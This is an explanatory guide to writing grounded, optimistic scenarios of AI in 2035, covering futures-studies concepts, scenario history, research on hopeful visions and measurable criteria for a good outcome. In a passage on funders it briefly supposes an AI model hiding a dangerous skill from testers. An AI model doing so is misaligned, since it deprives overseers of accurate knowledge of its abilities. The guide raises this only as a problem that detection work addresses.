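# How to write a grounded, optimistic scenario of AI in 2035

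## What a grounded optimistic scenario is

A grounded optimistic scenario is a written account of a good future, set at a near date, that shows how the world could get there from today's projects, institutions and limits. Most of its vocabulary comes from futures studies, the field that studies how people think about and prepare for the future. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the form in the 2020s, and several set their scenarios in 2035.

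A grounded optimistic scenario describes a hoped-for outcome and explains how it comes about. The claim "AI cures most diseases by 2035" gives only the outcome. A grounded version would include details such as a trial, a funder, a regulator and dates. In an invented example, a small company uses an AI model to design a drug for one inherited kidney disease and opens a first safety trial in 2027. A public research agency pays for the large trial in 2030, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug in 2034.

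This version covers only one disease instead of most diseases, but a reader can argue with it. The company, if it existed, would be a seed, a real project or institution that is still small and that the scenario shows growing. The opening of the first trial is a milestone, a dated event that an outsider could check. The large trial is probably the binding constraint, the slowest step, which limits how soon the drug can arrive no matter how fast an AI model proposes molecules. The agency's decision to pay is a granted assumption, a favourable event or choice that the author assumes without claiming it is likely. AI 2040: Plan A (2026), a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, depends on several granted assumptions.

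### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and utopias

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, which people can later score against what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the kidney drug a 40% chance of approval by the end of 2034. One outcome is weak evidence of her accuracy, but over many forecasts, about 40% of the events she gives a 40% chance should happen. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. She scores 0.36 if the drug is approved by then and 0.16 if it isn't.

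A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions, and it can fail to come true without being bad work. In 1977 the oil company Shell wrote three scenarios, of which at most one could come true. In "Carter Miracle" the US president's moral leadership restored confidence, in "Convalescence" recovery was slow, and in "Relapse" inflation rose sharply. A scenario is wrong if it has an internal fault, such as two steps that contradict each other, a step that exceeds a known limit, or a government that acts against its own interests for no stated reason.

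A plan is a course of action that somebody undertakes to carry out. It is wrong if its owner lacks the money or authority for it, or completes every step and still misses the goal. A utopia describes an ideal society without explaining how to reach it, so events cannot refute it. Critics can only show that its parts conflict or that people would not want to live there. The futurist Eleonora Masini distinguished the utopian approach from a visionary one, which deals with how a utopia could come about. A grounded optimistic scenario is visionary in this sense.

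Forecasts and scenarios can work together, because forecasters can put a probability on each milestone in a scenario even though nobody can score the whole story. AI Pathways (2025), by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes two futures. One is built on tool AI, which is powerful and often narrow AI that assists people and has little autonomy. The other follows d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration, which favours technologies that protect people and spread power. The institute's announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents both as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". Yet the institute also turned key milestones into questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

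### Exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) has the most convenient of the many schemes for sorting scenarios. It sorts them by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target. Each question has two types of scenario under it, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists by name. The electricity that AI data centres use can illustrate all six types.

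Predictive work includes forecasts, such as how much power data centres will draw in 2035 if present growth holds, and what-if studies, such as how much they will draw if a chip shortage begins in 2028. Explorative work includes external scenarios, about things the user cannot control, such as world gas prices, and strategic scenarios, about what could follow from the user's own choices, such as a grid operator's decision to charge data centres for new lines. Normative work begins with a target, such as getting all the power from clean sources. In a preserving scenario, people reach the target by adjusting present arrangements, perhaps by signing more of the wind and solar contracts they already use. In a transforming scenario, present arrangements prevent people from reaching the target, so somebody has to change them, for example by redesigning the electricity market.

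Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have. The older, narrower definition suits this report better because a hopeful scenario should not be read as a forecast. Excluding predictions leaves two kinds of scenario. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and describe what could happen, while normative scenarios start from a desired outcome and describe how it could come about.

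Several of the thirteen typologies that Hughes (2011) reviewed in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* divide scenarios this way. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) separate the question of whether a scenario includes norms from whether its author works forwards from the present or backwards from the end. They also found that hybrids are common in practice.

Recent AI scenarios support this. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), is exploratory, and officials can test policies against the futures it describes. The five futures in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which include a plateau in capabilities, are also exploratory. *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story of a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), is mostly exploratory too, and its authors say they hope it does not happen. But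 they also wrote a second, normative ending, in which they tried to reach a good outcome from the same bad position, and they found it harder to write than the first.

### The futures cone

Futurists often draw the range of futures as a cone that widens from the present. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces the idea to a 1978 article by Norman Henchey, who discussed four classes of future: possible, plausible, probable and preferable. Charles Taylor drew a "cone of plausibility" in 1990, with a second cone running back into the past. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold put Henchey's four classes into a cone in 1994. Voros began using a version in 2000 and added classes until he had seven.

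The table lists his classes from narrowest to broadest, except for "preferable", which comes last because it follows a different rule. The example claims are all about medicine, and readers may want to move some of them to a different class.

| Class | Voros's meaning | A claim about AI and medicine in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | The present continues along its trend | Drug companies use AI at more stages of research, and trials take as long as they do now |
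| Probable | Likely, usually on current trends | A regulator has approved at least one drug whose molecule an AI system designed |
| Plausible | Could happen, on present understanding of how the world works | In a few diseases, the time from first human dose to approval has halved |
| Possible | Might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet | AI has cured most diseases |
| Preposterous | People judge it ridiculous or impossible | Nobody anywhere dies of disease |
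| Potential | Everything beyond the present moment | Any of these, and futures that nobody has imagined |
| Preferable | Should happen, on someone's values | Patients in Malawi get a new drug in the same year as patients in Switzerland |

The first six classes nest, so anything probable is also plausible and possible. Preferable futures can fall in any of these classes, because people can want anything from the projected future to a preposterous one. A grounded optimistic scenario should be both preferable and plausible, and it will usually not be probable. Authors therefore also need to describe their default path, which is what they expect to happen if nobody acts unusually well. This path may differ from the projected future, since an author can expect a trend to change without anyone's help.

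A scenario is plausible if it could happen given what is known, even if it probably won't. For example, if a scenario has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33% (0.8^5).

Voros treats the classes as subjective judgements made at a particular moment. His standard example is the first Moon landing, which passed through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. People now disagree about where claims about AI belong. *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of this decade. *AI in 2035* (2025), a hopeful essay on a personal site, calls scenarios of imminent general intelligence very unlikely. It assumes that commercially useful general agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are ten years away, and describes this assumption as "mild". The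 assumption already looks strained in 2026, as companies pay for agents to do much of their programming. Anyone who places a claim in the cone should state the beliefs about AI behind that choice.

John Verdon, a reader of Voros's post, made the deeper objection that probability makes sense for a die because its faces are known in advance, but nobody knows the full set of futures. He also thought the cone's straight sides suggest steady change, when real change may be exponential or come in sudden shifts. Both points are reasons not to treat the diagram as a measurement, but they matter less when it is used as a prompt. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes such a use in a workshop at Georgetown University, where students and faculty imagined AI futures of each of the four older types and then drafted basic policies for them.

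### Detailed and still ungrounded

Hopeful scenarios range from aspirational to realistic. In the most aspirational ones, the author chooses an outcome because it is good and gives little thought to how to reach it. Every step in the most realistic ones relies on something that already exists, or on an actor with a known motive and the means to act. Few authors want either extreme, because a wholly aspirational scenario is a utopia set in a particular year, and a wholly realistic one comes close to what would happen by default, which requires no hope.

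A scenario can be detailed without being realistic. *AI in 2035* runs in three phases, from a plateau in 2025–2028 through a "pro-human turn" to "lean intelligence" in 2030–2035, when new learning methods cut the computing needed to adapt a model by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It describes labels for humane AI modelled on organic food labels, a fall in AI company valuations and new uses for old data centres. But the actors are mostly "public agencies", "NGOs" and "values-driven startups", and hardly any named body does a particular thing in a particular year. The author acknowledges this and writes that clear descriptions of what needs to happen, when and how, may come later. He also explains that he gave his assumptions to four AI systems, questioned them over several rounds, and cut down and rewrote more than eight thousand words of chat. Detail of that kind is now very easy to produce, so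 it is poor evidence that anyone has checked whether the steps in the scenario could happen.

Specific details can also be wrong. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's Effective Altruism Forum announcement of AI Pathways went through the d/acc future item by item. He objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' worth of power, and that container farms that depend on artificial light are inefficient and costly. He agreed with other items, such as local energy projects that cover their costs by selling services to the grid. His objections do not refute the scenario, but they show that concrete details let readers check it. He could judge the cost of container farms only because AI Pathways named them, and "a trust economy" is too vague to check in this way.

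### From nuclear war to AI safety

Scenario writing began with imagined disasters. As Hughes recounts, Herman Kahn took the word "scenario" from the film industry while working on nuclear strategy in circles associated with RAND, a research organisation founded in 1946 to serve the US Air Force. Kahn believed that officials who refused to picture a nuclear war would be worse at preventing one and at saving lives if one came. In *On Escalation* (1965) he arranged the acts of two hostile powers on a seven-stage ladder and stressed that governments could climb down as well as up.

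France had a more hopeful tradition. In 1957 Gaston Berger founded a centre for what came to be called *la prospective*, and Pierre Massé brought its methods into national planning. Its practitioners worked for a government that could change much of what they studied, so they cared less about outside shocks than about finding where action could change the course of events. Massé wrote of preparing a future that people hope for rather than foreseeing a probable one, and his approach is closer than Kahn's to today's optimistic scenarios.

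Shell made the method famous. Its 1965 planning system looked six years ahead, which the company soon found too short for oil projects. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his team first combined the obvious uncertainties into four futures, which gave managers nothing to act on. The team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. It expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would eventually gain more from higher prices than from higher output. By 1972, before the 1973 embargo, Shell's managers had read that power could pass from the buyers of oil to its producers. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, present this as a success. Both once worked for Shell and drew on interviews with its veterans, so their account is sympathetic, but they also record that the company nearly closed the operation at least three times.

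Shell's planners knew the French work but avoided judging what should happen. In their history, Wilkinson and Kupers raise a serious objection to optimistic scenarios. They warn that when planners contrast a good future with a bad one, managers find "nothing to learn in heaven" and don't want to look at hell.

John Robinson, a researcher on energy and the environment, took the opposite view in papers published between 1982 and 1990. He argued that forecasts presented as objective hide how much political choices can change the result. He thought it more honest to state the desired future openly and work backwards to the steps that would have to come before it, a method called backcasting. He calls the method "explicitly normative" in a passage reproduced by The Cynefin Company, a consultancy. Hughes criticises Robinson for first checking whether an energy future was technically feasible and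 then drawing out the politics in a separate step, an approach that many later studies copied. Such studies can easily leave out the people who would have to act, and an AI scenario that moves straight from a scientific breakthrough to its benefits leaves them out too.

South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios partly answer Shell's objection. During the country's transition from apartheid to democracy, the former Shell planner Adam Kahane led politicians, activists, academics and business people in developing four stories about the years 1992 to 2002. Three ended badly. In the fourth, "Flight of the Flamingos", an inclusive settlement and cautious economic policy brought lasting growth. The group had not assumed that things would go well, and Hughes considers the failures as informative as the success. The optimistic story was instructive because its outcome depended on choices that people in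 the other three got wrong.

People in AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from advanced AI, have complained that nobody was describing a very good future. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers, write that visions of AI's benefits shrank as the technology came closer. People who feared extinction concentrated on avoiding it, people in policy kept quiet about radical benefits so as not to look strange, and rapid progress drew attention to concrete machine-learning research. Rudolf and Florence add that gloomy writing might help bring about what it predicts, since AI systems learn about AI partly from what people write about it. That idea is speculative, and their account of the field is an impression rather than a count. Their own essay describes household robots, AI tutors and the end of most disease, but gives very few dates or named institutions, so its vision has little grounding.

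The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* likewise finds positive visions "in short supply". The non-profit, which works on risks from powerful technologies, lists several responses: a worldbuilding contest in 2022, a course in which learners design their own 2035 scenarios, AI Pathways, and Tomorrow's AI, a set of thirteen scenarios, some good and some bad. By late 2025, hopeful stories in themselves were no longer scarce.

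### Why 2035

From late 2026, the year 2035 is eight or nine years away. In *Imaginable*, the game designer McGonigal reports that professional futurists commonly look ten years ahead because that is long enough for technologies to scale up and for social movements to win. She adds that a ten-year view helps people consider changes they would otherwise dismiss and leaves them time to prepare. These points are about imagination, and a grounded scenario needs a further reason for looking that far ahead.

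Wack's "predetermined elements" are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know of the flood days before it reaches them. Much of what will shape 2035 is already under way. A power station that a utility starts to build now will most likely still be running then. At the pace of recent decades, when a drug commonly took most of ten years to go from its first human trial to approval, most of the new medicines of 2035 are already in clinics or laboratories. Laws that parliaments pass this year will shape what companies do in 2035, unless somebody repeals them. An author who writes about 2060 can use almost none of this, though *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

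The span also has to leave time for institutions to change. Nine years is enough for a determined country, since South Africa replaced its whole system of government between 1990 and 1994. But it may be too short for a reluctant company. Shell's chairman told his scenario team to consider sustainability in the mid-1980s, and the company's report acknowledging the challenge of climate change didn't come out until 1998.

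AI itself fits the span least well. Hughes points out that Wack could be so sure of his conclusions because he studied a single market over a few years, in which the main actors' motives were clear and stayed fixed. Nobody can assume that about governments, AI companies and the public up to 2035. GO-Science stops at 2030. And if *AI 2027* is right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, 2035 will come after it, when today's trials and power stations may matter much less. An author who chooses 2035 has to decide how capable AI will be by then, and say so early, because that affects how much everything already under way will matter.

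## Deciding what the scenario is for and what counts as going well

An author has to decide who the scenario is for and what would count as success. People write hopeful scenarios mainly to motivate readers, guide policy, find projects worth funding or open a debate. Each purpose calls for a different length, kind of detail and degree of candour about the odds.

### Purposes and readers

Rudolf and Florence wrote their essay on AI's benefits to motivate people. They think a strong culture needs a story about what it is working towards. A piece like theirs can be short and leave out budgets and legal powers, but it has to give readers something to do.

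GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is mainly for government departments and the experts who advise them, and all five of its scenarios are deliberately unfavourable. The scenarios include no new government policy, so that officials can try their own ideas in each one. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought a good outcome would need new policy. The report then suggests that officials write down the future they want and work backwards from it. They can write one preferred future, which suits a strategy that could shape most of what happens. Or they can take each of the five scenarios and change only the parts that Britain can influence, since they have limited control over how capable AI becomes or who owns it.

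A scenario written for officials should separate what they control from what they don't. It will probably run to dozens of pages, because it has to specify which body acts, its legal powers and the cost. It should also give odds for each important step, so that officials know where they need a fallback.

A funder needs detail on only a few parts of a scenario. If the scenario depends on a cheap test that detects whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous skill, she will want to know who is working on such a test, what they would do with another $2 million and what result would make them stop. She can accept long odds. If the grant has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth $100 million, its expected benefit is $10 million, or five times its cost. But if the true chance is 1%, the expected benefit is $1 million, or half the cost. An author who rounds the odds up to sound hopeful can cost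 the funder a lot of money.

For public debate, a few pages are usually enough, and two or more versions work better than one. In the British workshops described below, people worked from summaries of the GO-Science scenarios. Exact odds matter less than a fair account of each version's downsides and who would bear them. An author who wants to serve several kinds of reader can publish a short story with a detailed annex, as long as the story doesn't sound more certain than the annex.

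### Whether hopeful visions change what people do

Some evidence suggests that imagining success makes people try less hard. Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues found that students who had happier fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. The researchers found similar patterns among people looking for work, recovering from hip surgery or trying to lose weight. These were correlations, so they could not show that the fantasies caused the failures.

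*Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments with American students. In one, 164 women spent six minutes writing down daydreams about wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes, but about half of them had to spend the last three minutes questioning whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people get ready for effort, fell by about 1.7 mmHg among the women who kept to pleasant thoughts and hardly changed among the others. The effect was small, with the instructions explaining about 2.4% of the variation in the change.

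Another experiment offered 50 students a chance at a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined winning it rated their energy at 2.18 on a five-point scale, against 2.75 for those who imagined that things would not go so well. Gloomy thoughts might simply have raised energy, so the next experiment compared positive fantasies with neutral ones. Forty-nine students daydreamed about the coming week, and 40 of them returned at the end of it. Those who had imagined everything going well felt less energetic at the start (2.27 against 3.00) and reported a less successful week (5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale). In the last experiment, with 80 students, positive fantasies lowered energy more when they concerned a pressing need.

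All four experiments point the same way, but they used small groups of students with minor personal goals, and several results were barely statistically significant. They give an author a reason to be careful with pleasant description, though they don't show that a hopeful book about AI would make a civil servant work less hard.

Oettingen's group recommends mental contrasting, in which a person imagines a goal and then the obstacles to it. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes the fantasy as a background against which people picture those obstacles. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, report four experiments in which contrasting led to strong commitment when people expected to succeed and weak commitment when they didn't. People who only fantasised, or who thought only about the present, showed moderate commitment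 whatever their expectations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, which covers mental contrasting combined with if-then plans, likewise describes people postponing or dropping wishes they think are unlikely to come true.

If this carries over to scenarios, being candid about the odds will put some readers off, which may be good when it frees them to work on something more promising. This effect also suggests that a reader who might help should see the odds for her own part of the work rather than for the whole scenario. Someone who could run a drug trial needs to know the chance that her trial will work, which may be high even when the chance of the whole scenario is very low.

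Visions of a whole society seem to work differently from private daydreams. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested three effects that the sociologist Ruth Levitas had attributed to utopias: they can move people to seek change, make them more critical of the present or give them an escape from it. In one experiment with 201 Americans, participants who first wrote about their own ideal society scored 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act for change, for example by volunteering or giving money. A control group that went straight to the questions scored 4.34. The difference is 0.34 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium in psychology. The writers were also less satisfied with society as it is (2.61 against 3.18), and no more drawn to escapism.

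A further experiment with 197 people varied the order. Writing about an ideal society made people more willing to act, and describing present society afterwards made no measurable difference. But people who described the present first and the ideal second were no more willing to act than people who never thought about an ideal. Fernando and colleagues suggest that anyone who pictures an ideal society compares it with the real one without prompting. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and in a 2019 review, *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues), they concede that their support for mental contrasting was incomplete.

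Most scenarios start from today and work forwards to a happy ending. The result about order suggests that an author who wants to motivate readers could try describing the good 2035 first and then going back to the obstacles to it. One experiment is weak evidence, but the approach is easy to try.

The content of the vision matters too. The 2019 review describes studies, then unpublished, in which people imagined either a "Green" utopia, where everyone had enough and nature thrived, or a "Sci-Fi" utopia, where advanced technology met people's wants and made them prosperous. The Green utopia made people who liked it more willing to work for change, and they gave more to an environmental charity. The Sci-Fi utopia had no such effect, even on people who liked it. The choice of an environmental charity favored the Green utopia, but the Sci-Fi utopia had no effect on the other measures either.

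Fernando and colleagues offer two explanations. People felt their own actions could make a difference to the Green society, but they may assume that experts will deliver the Sci-Fi one without them. They also expected people in the Green society to be warmer to one another. Both explanations count against the typical optimistic AI scenario, which has plenty of abundance but gives ordinary readers very little to do. An author can respond by giving real work to nurses, teachers, local councillors and voters.

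Readers' politics may also change the effect. In an experiment in Panayiotou's doctoral thesis, *(Im)possible Worlds* (2020), liberals who imagined ideal worlds became more critical of the existing system, while conservatives became more supportive of it. In two later studies, before the 2016 US and 2017 British elections, people became more critical whatever their politics. He also found that people with idealistic beliefs about social change were more likely to support violence against other groups, while those with realistic beliefs tended to support it less, though his experiments only partly confirmed that link. Still, it is a reason for the scenario to cover what happens to people who don't share the author's vision.

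None of this shows that a published scenario changes what its readers do. The participants in Fernando and colleagues' experiments spent a few minutes writing about their own ideal societies, then answered questions about their intentions. A scenario's readers get a long account of somebody else's vision, and the important outcome is whether they act months later. A better test would randomly assign readers to a hopeful scenario, the same scenario with its obstacles included, a grim scenario or an unrelated article, then count how many sign up for something a month later. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 140 people in each. If reading works half as well as writing, they would need about 540 in each.

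### Six criteria for "goes well"

In 2015 the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" as the counterpart of existential risk, the risk of losing most of the value the future could hold. Existential hope is the chance of an event after which the future's expected value is much higher than before. They called such an event a eucatastrophe, a word they took from J. R. R. Tolkien. The idea explains why some people care so much about getting through the next decade well. But nobody in 2035 will be able to measure the expected value of the whole future, so a scenario needs criteria that an outsider can check by then.

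The table turns "goes well" into six of them. The thresholds are illustrations, and an author may have good reasons to choose others.

| Criterion | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Deaths in any one event that independent investigators trace mainly to an AI system or its misuse | No event with more than 1,000 deaths between 2026 and 2035 |
| People can correct AI systems | Unannounced drills in which an outside inspector orders a company to stop or roll back its most capable system | The company succeeds within an hour in every drill from 2033 |
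| Dispersed power | Concentration of ownership of the computing power used for advanced AI | A Herfindahl-Hirschman index below 1,800 |
| Shared income | Growth in the median household's real income after taxes and benefits, compared with growth in output per person | The median grows at least as fast in countries with most of the world's people |
| Better health | Deaths before the age of five per 1,000 live births | 25 or fewer in every country |
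| Preserved agency | Survey answers on how much free choice and control people have over their lives | Averages no lower than in the early 2020s in nine countries out of ten |

The health threshold comes from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which set it for 2030. Borrowed thresholds are useful because the author can't adjust them to suit the story. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is also borrowed, from competition law. It is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share, so a single owner scores 10,000 and five equal owners score 2,000. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and it takes at least six owners to score below that. The index measures only power that comes from ownership, though, and a government that owned no computers could still order every company on its territory to obey it.

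"No catastrophe" has a different weakness, because a world can meet it by luck. With a 10% risk of disaster each year, the chance of avoiding one for nine years would still be about 39% (0.9^9). An author should therefore also include a measure of how safe the world was along the way, such as how often inspectors found dangerous faults in models before release and how often they found them after.

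Survey answers can also overstate agency, because people can feel in control while software steers them. A second indicator could come from behaviour, for instance the share of people who get a human decision within 30 days when they appeal against an automated refusal of a loan or a benefit.

A country could meet the income threshold with higher wages, public services or something like the income dividend in AI 2040, because the criteria don't specify the means. An author who fixes the criteria before writing the story will find it harder to redefine success when a step turns out to be difficult.

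### Fast growth against time for consent

GO-Science lists the pace of change as one of the points on which people disagree about the best future. Faster development should bring benefits sooner, but many people want to slow down so that regulators can keep up. A small calculation with invented growth rates shows what is at stake.

If rapid use of AI made an economy grow by 5% a year from 2026 to 2035, it would end 55% larger (1.05^9). In a slower version, the government first spends two years seeking public consent through hearings and new laws. The economy grows by 2% a year during those two years and 5% a year for the next seven, so it ends 46% larger. Output in 2035 is about 6% lower than in the fast version, a gap equal to a little over a year of fast growth.

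The fast version also risks a strong public backlash, as in one GO-Science scenario where businesses automate work quickly and keep the rewards. If a backlash held growth at 2% for four of the nine years, the economy would end up 38% larger, a smaller gain than in the slower version. On these numbers, the slower version gives more expected output only if the chance of a backlash is above about 51%.

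So growth alone can't justify waiting unless a backlash is more likely than not. An author who prefers the slower version has to argue that consent matters in itself, or that the two-year delay reduces a danger that output figures leave out, while one who prefers the faster version has to explain why people would accept it. Whatever its benefits, delay also means that some people die who would have lived if a medical system had arrived two years earlier.

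The author can also treat different uses of AI differently. Hospitals might adopt a tool for reading scans after ordinary medical trials, while a system that would replace most office work in a region would first need approval by vote. This delays fewer of AI's benefits than a general delay would, but somebody has to decide which uses need a vote, and companies will argue that theirs don't.

When criteria conflict, a sensible rule is to treat the first two in the table as minimum requirements, so that no amount of income makes up for a catastrophe or for systems that people can't correct. The author can trade off the other four against one another within stated limits. Some authors will reject this ranking, and they should publish their own.

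### Whose idea of good

Every indicator in the table reflects somebody's values. Two exercises, one with experts and one with the public, show how much an author could miss by relying only on her own.

Anderson and Rainie (2025), in *Being Human in 2035*, invited more than 2,000 technology experts to say how AI would change people over the following decade. Between late December 2024 and 1 February 2025, 301 of them answered at least one question for the project, which is based at Elon University in North Carolina. They expected mostly negative change in nine of twelve human traits:

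- social and emotional intelligence
- capacity and willingness to think deeply
- trust in shared values and norms
- confidence in one's own abilities
- empathy and moral judgement
- mental well-being
- sense of agency
- sense of identity and purpose
- metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking

More of them expected mostly positive change than any other outcome for the other three: curiosity and capacity to learn, decision-making and problem-solving, and creativity. On deep thinking, half expected more harm than good and 21% expected the reverse. The psychologist Russell Poldrack argued that most people dislike mental effort, so AI that reasons well will let them avoid it and their ability to think deeply will wither.

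Yet the same experts were less gloomy about the overall effect on being human. Half expected roughly equal amounts of good and bad change, 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% mostly good ones. Some may have given more weight to the three traits the group was hopeful about, or to benefits not on the list.

Anderson and Rainie call the exercise non-scientific. At most 15% of the people they invited took part, and worried experts may have been more likely to reply. The results are poor evidence of what will happen by 2035. They are more useful for checking a list of criteria, because a world could meet the thresholds for income and health while most people got worse at thinking for themselves. To detect that decline, an author could add a reasoning test that teenagers take every few years without AI.

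The British exercise was much smaller and more in-depth. The research company Thinks ran it for GO-Science, bringing together 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended one workshop in person and one online. They ranked safety, capability, breadth of use and constraints on AI, discussed the five scenarios, and then talked about who should do what.

The participants wanted AI to be useful, but never at the expense of safety, and they wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities. They saw mass job losses as inevitable, along with the public backlash in the automation scenario. Many wanted the government to tax the gains from AI and spend the money on retraining and other public needs. The benefits they named included higher productivity, economic growth and a better quality of life. One participant expected the biggest gains in medicine and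 thought that finding cures in even half the time would make AI worth it.

The participants preferred "AI Disappoints", a scenario in which the technology improves slowly and investors lose interest. One of them remarked that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". This preference doesn't show that the public wants weak AI. The participants chose the least frightening of five scenarios, all unfavourable by design, without seeing a detailed good one. None of the five showed a government doing anything new about the risks. The participants also wanted to avoid a future in which AI was too weak to bring real benefits.

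That is a reason to show the public hopeful scenarios, including their downsides. But people in the workshops found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and they had expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios. A story that opened with growth and mentioned safety only near the end would have lost them quickly.

Consulting people won't settle every question. GO-Science found wide support for some goals, such as better technical safety, less bias, more skills and closer international cooperation, but disagreement about the pace of change, who should benefit and how freely companies should release powerful models. Free release spreads power, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it, so the second and third criteria in the table conflict here. An author should decide such questions openly and note who would object.

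### The objection that hopeful visions are promotion

AI companies benefit from high hopes for AI, which attract investors, customers and staff, and make regulation look like an obstacle to curing disease. Critics therefore suspect that optimistic visions are advertising. Some people in the industry see this problem too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes AI's benefits at length in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but writes that he had said little about them before, partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist.

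The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't make a vision false. A company that sells vaccines gains from claims about vaccines, and many of those claims are true. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for what the author has left out. Companies promoting a vision usually describe its benefits in detail and say little about who pays, who loses work or who could stop them if something went wrong. They also tend to assume that the good future depends on their own success.

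Readers can check for this by asking what people give up by publishing the vision. A company gives up nothing by writing that AI will end most disease, but if it writes that outside inspectors will be able to shut down its best model by 2030, people can hold it to that date. The dispersed-power criterion is useful for the same reason, since a company that dominates its market would fail it.

Writers outside the companies have interests too. Non-profits depend on donors and campaign for causes, and officials may want to defend their policies. All of them can state who paid for the work and what they stand to gain. But if outside writers stop writing hopeful scenarios to avoid looking like salesmen, only the companies will be left to write them. Rudolf and Florence think profit and product considerations increasingly drive OpenAI, which began with much larger ambitions. They also complain that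 the loudest technological optimists seem unable to imagine anything beyond successful AI start-ups.

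## Choosing which favourable events to assume

An optimistic author has to assume that some things go better than she expects. If she doesn't list those assumptions, readers can't separate her hopes from her expectations, and she may lose track of the difference herself. A simple procedure keeps them apart:

1. Write the default path first, in a page or two.
2. List every point at which the hopeful story departs from it.
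3. For each departure, name who must act and why they might.
4. Label each element of the story as wanted, neutral or included for realism.

Suppose an author writes a scenario in which a country's hospitals pool their scans to train an AI model that finds cancers earlier. On her default path, each hospital keeps its scans to itself. The scenario departs from that path in 2028, when a health minister orders the hospitals to share their scans because he has promised to cut waiting times before an election. The author wants that order. She doesn't want the country's largest software company to get the contract for the model, but she includes it for realism because she thinks a hurried ministry would choose that company. The programme starts in the north only because it has to start somewhere, so that detail is neutral. Unless she labels which events she wants, which she includes for realism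 and which are neutral, a reader could easily think she was recommending the software company.

It is usually better to assume favourable choices and to vary the facts that nobody controls. For example, a scenario can assume that a minister orders hospitals to share scans, but should vary whether a new training method works. Özcan and colleagues combine fast or gradual AI progress with centralised or decentralised control, and their five core scenarios have two endings each. GO-Science varies six uncertainties in a similar way. An author with room for only one scenario can at least add a paragraph about what would happen if an assumed fact turned out to be false.

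### The three assumptions of *AI in 2035*

The essay *AI in 2035* is short enough to put through the whole procedure. Its author's recipe is to let a few altered assumptions play out over 10 to 15 years, keep the story realistic and add "a pinch of hope". He makes three assumptions:

- AI makes no fundamental leap towards general intelligence, and general-purpose agents remain ten years away from being commercially useful.
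- Developers find ways to design "pro-human" AI, which doesn't weaken people's relationships, autonomy or sense of purpose.
- Within ten years, methods inspired by neuroscience let AI systems keep learning after their first training and cut the computing they need by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

He calls these assumptions mild because, he writes, AI experts consider each at least likely. But the people he cites on the technology, such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, are well known for doubting that general intelligence is close. Other experts would call the first assumption unlikely.

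Coding agents have also cast doubt on it. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander dates their "quick takeover" to early 2026, only months after the essay appeared. Windfall Trust's AI economics newsletter issue *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that senior and heavy users of OpenAI's products mostly work with its coding agent.

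One could fairly answer that programming is one trade and that a general agent would have to manage many. But the essay's plot depends on agents disappointing investors. The investors then leave, the big AI companies lose their way, and public agencies and small firms get a chance to set new standards. If agents are useful in even one large industry, investors have a reason to stay.

The pro-human assumption therefore depends on the first one. Nothing in 2026 has refuted the pro-human assumption, mainly because the essay contains no prediction about it that could turn out false. One such prediction would be that by 2029 the Dutch government will buy only chatbots that have passed an independent test for emotional dependence.

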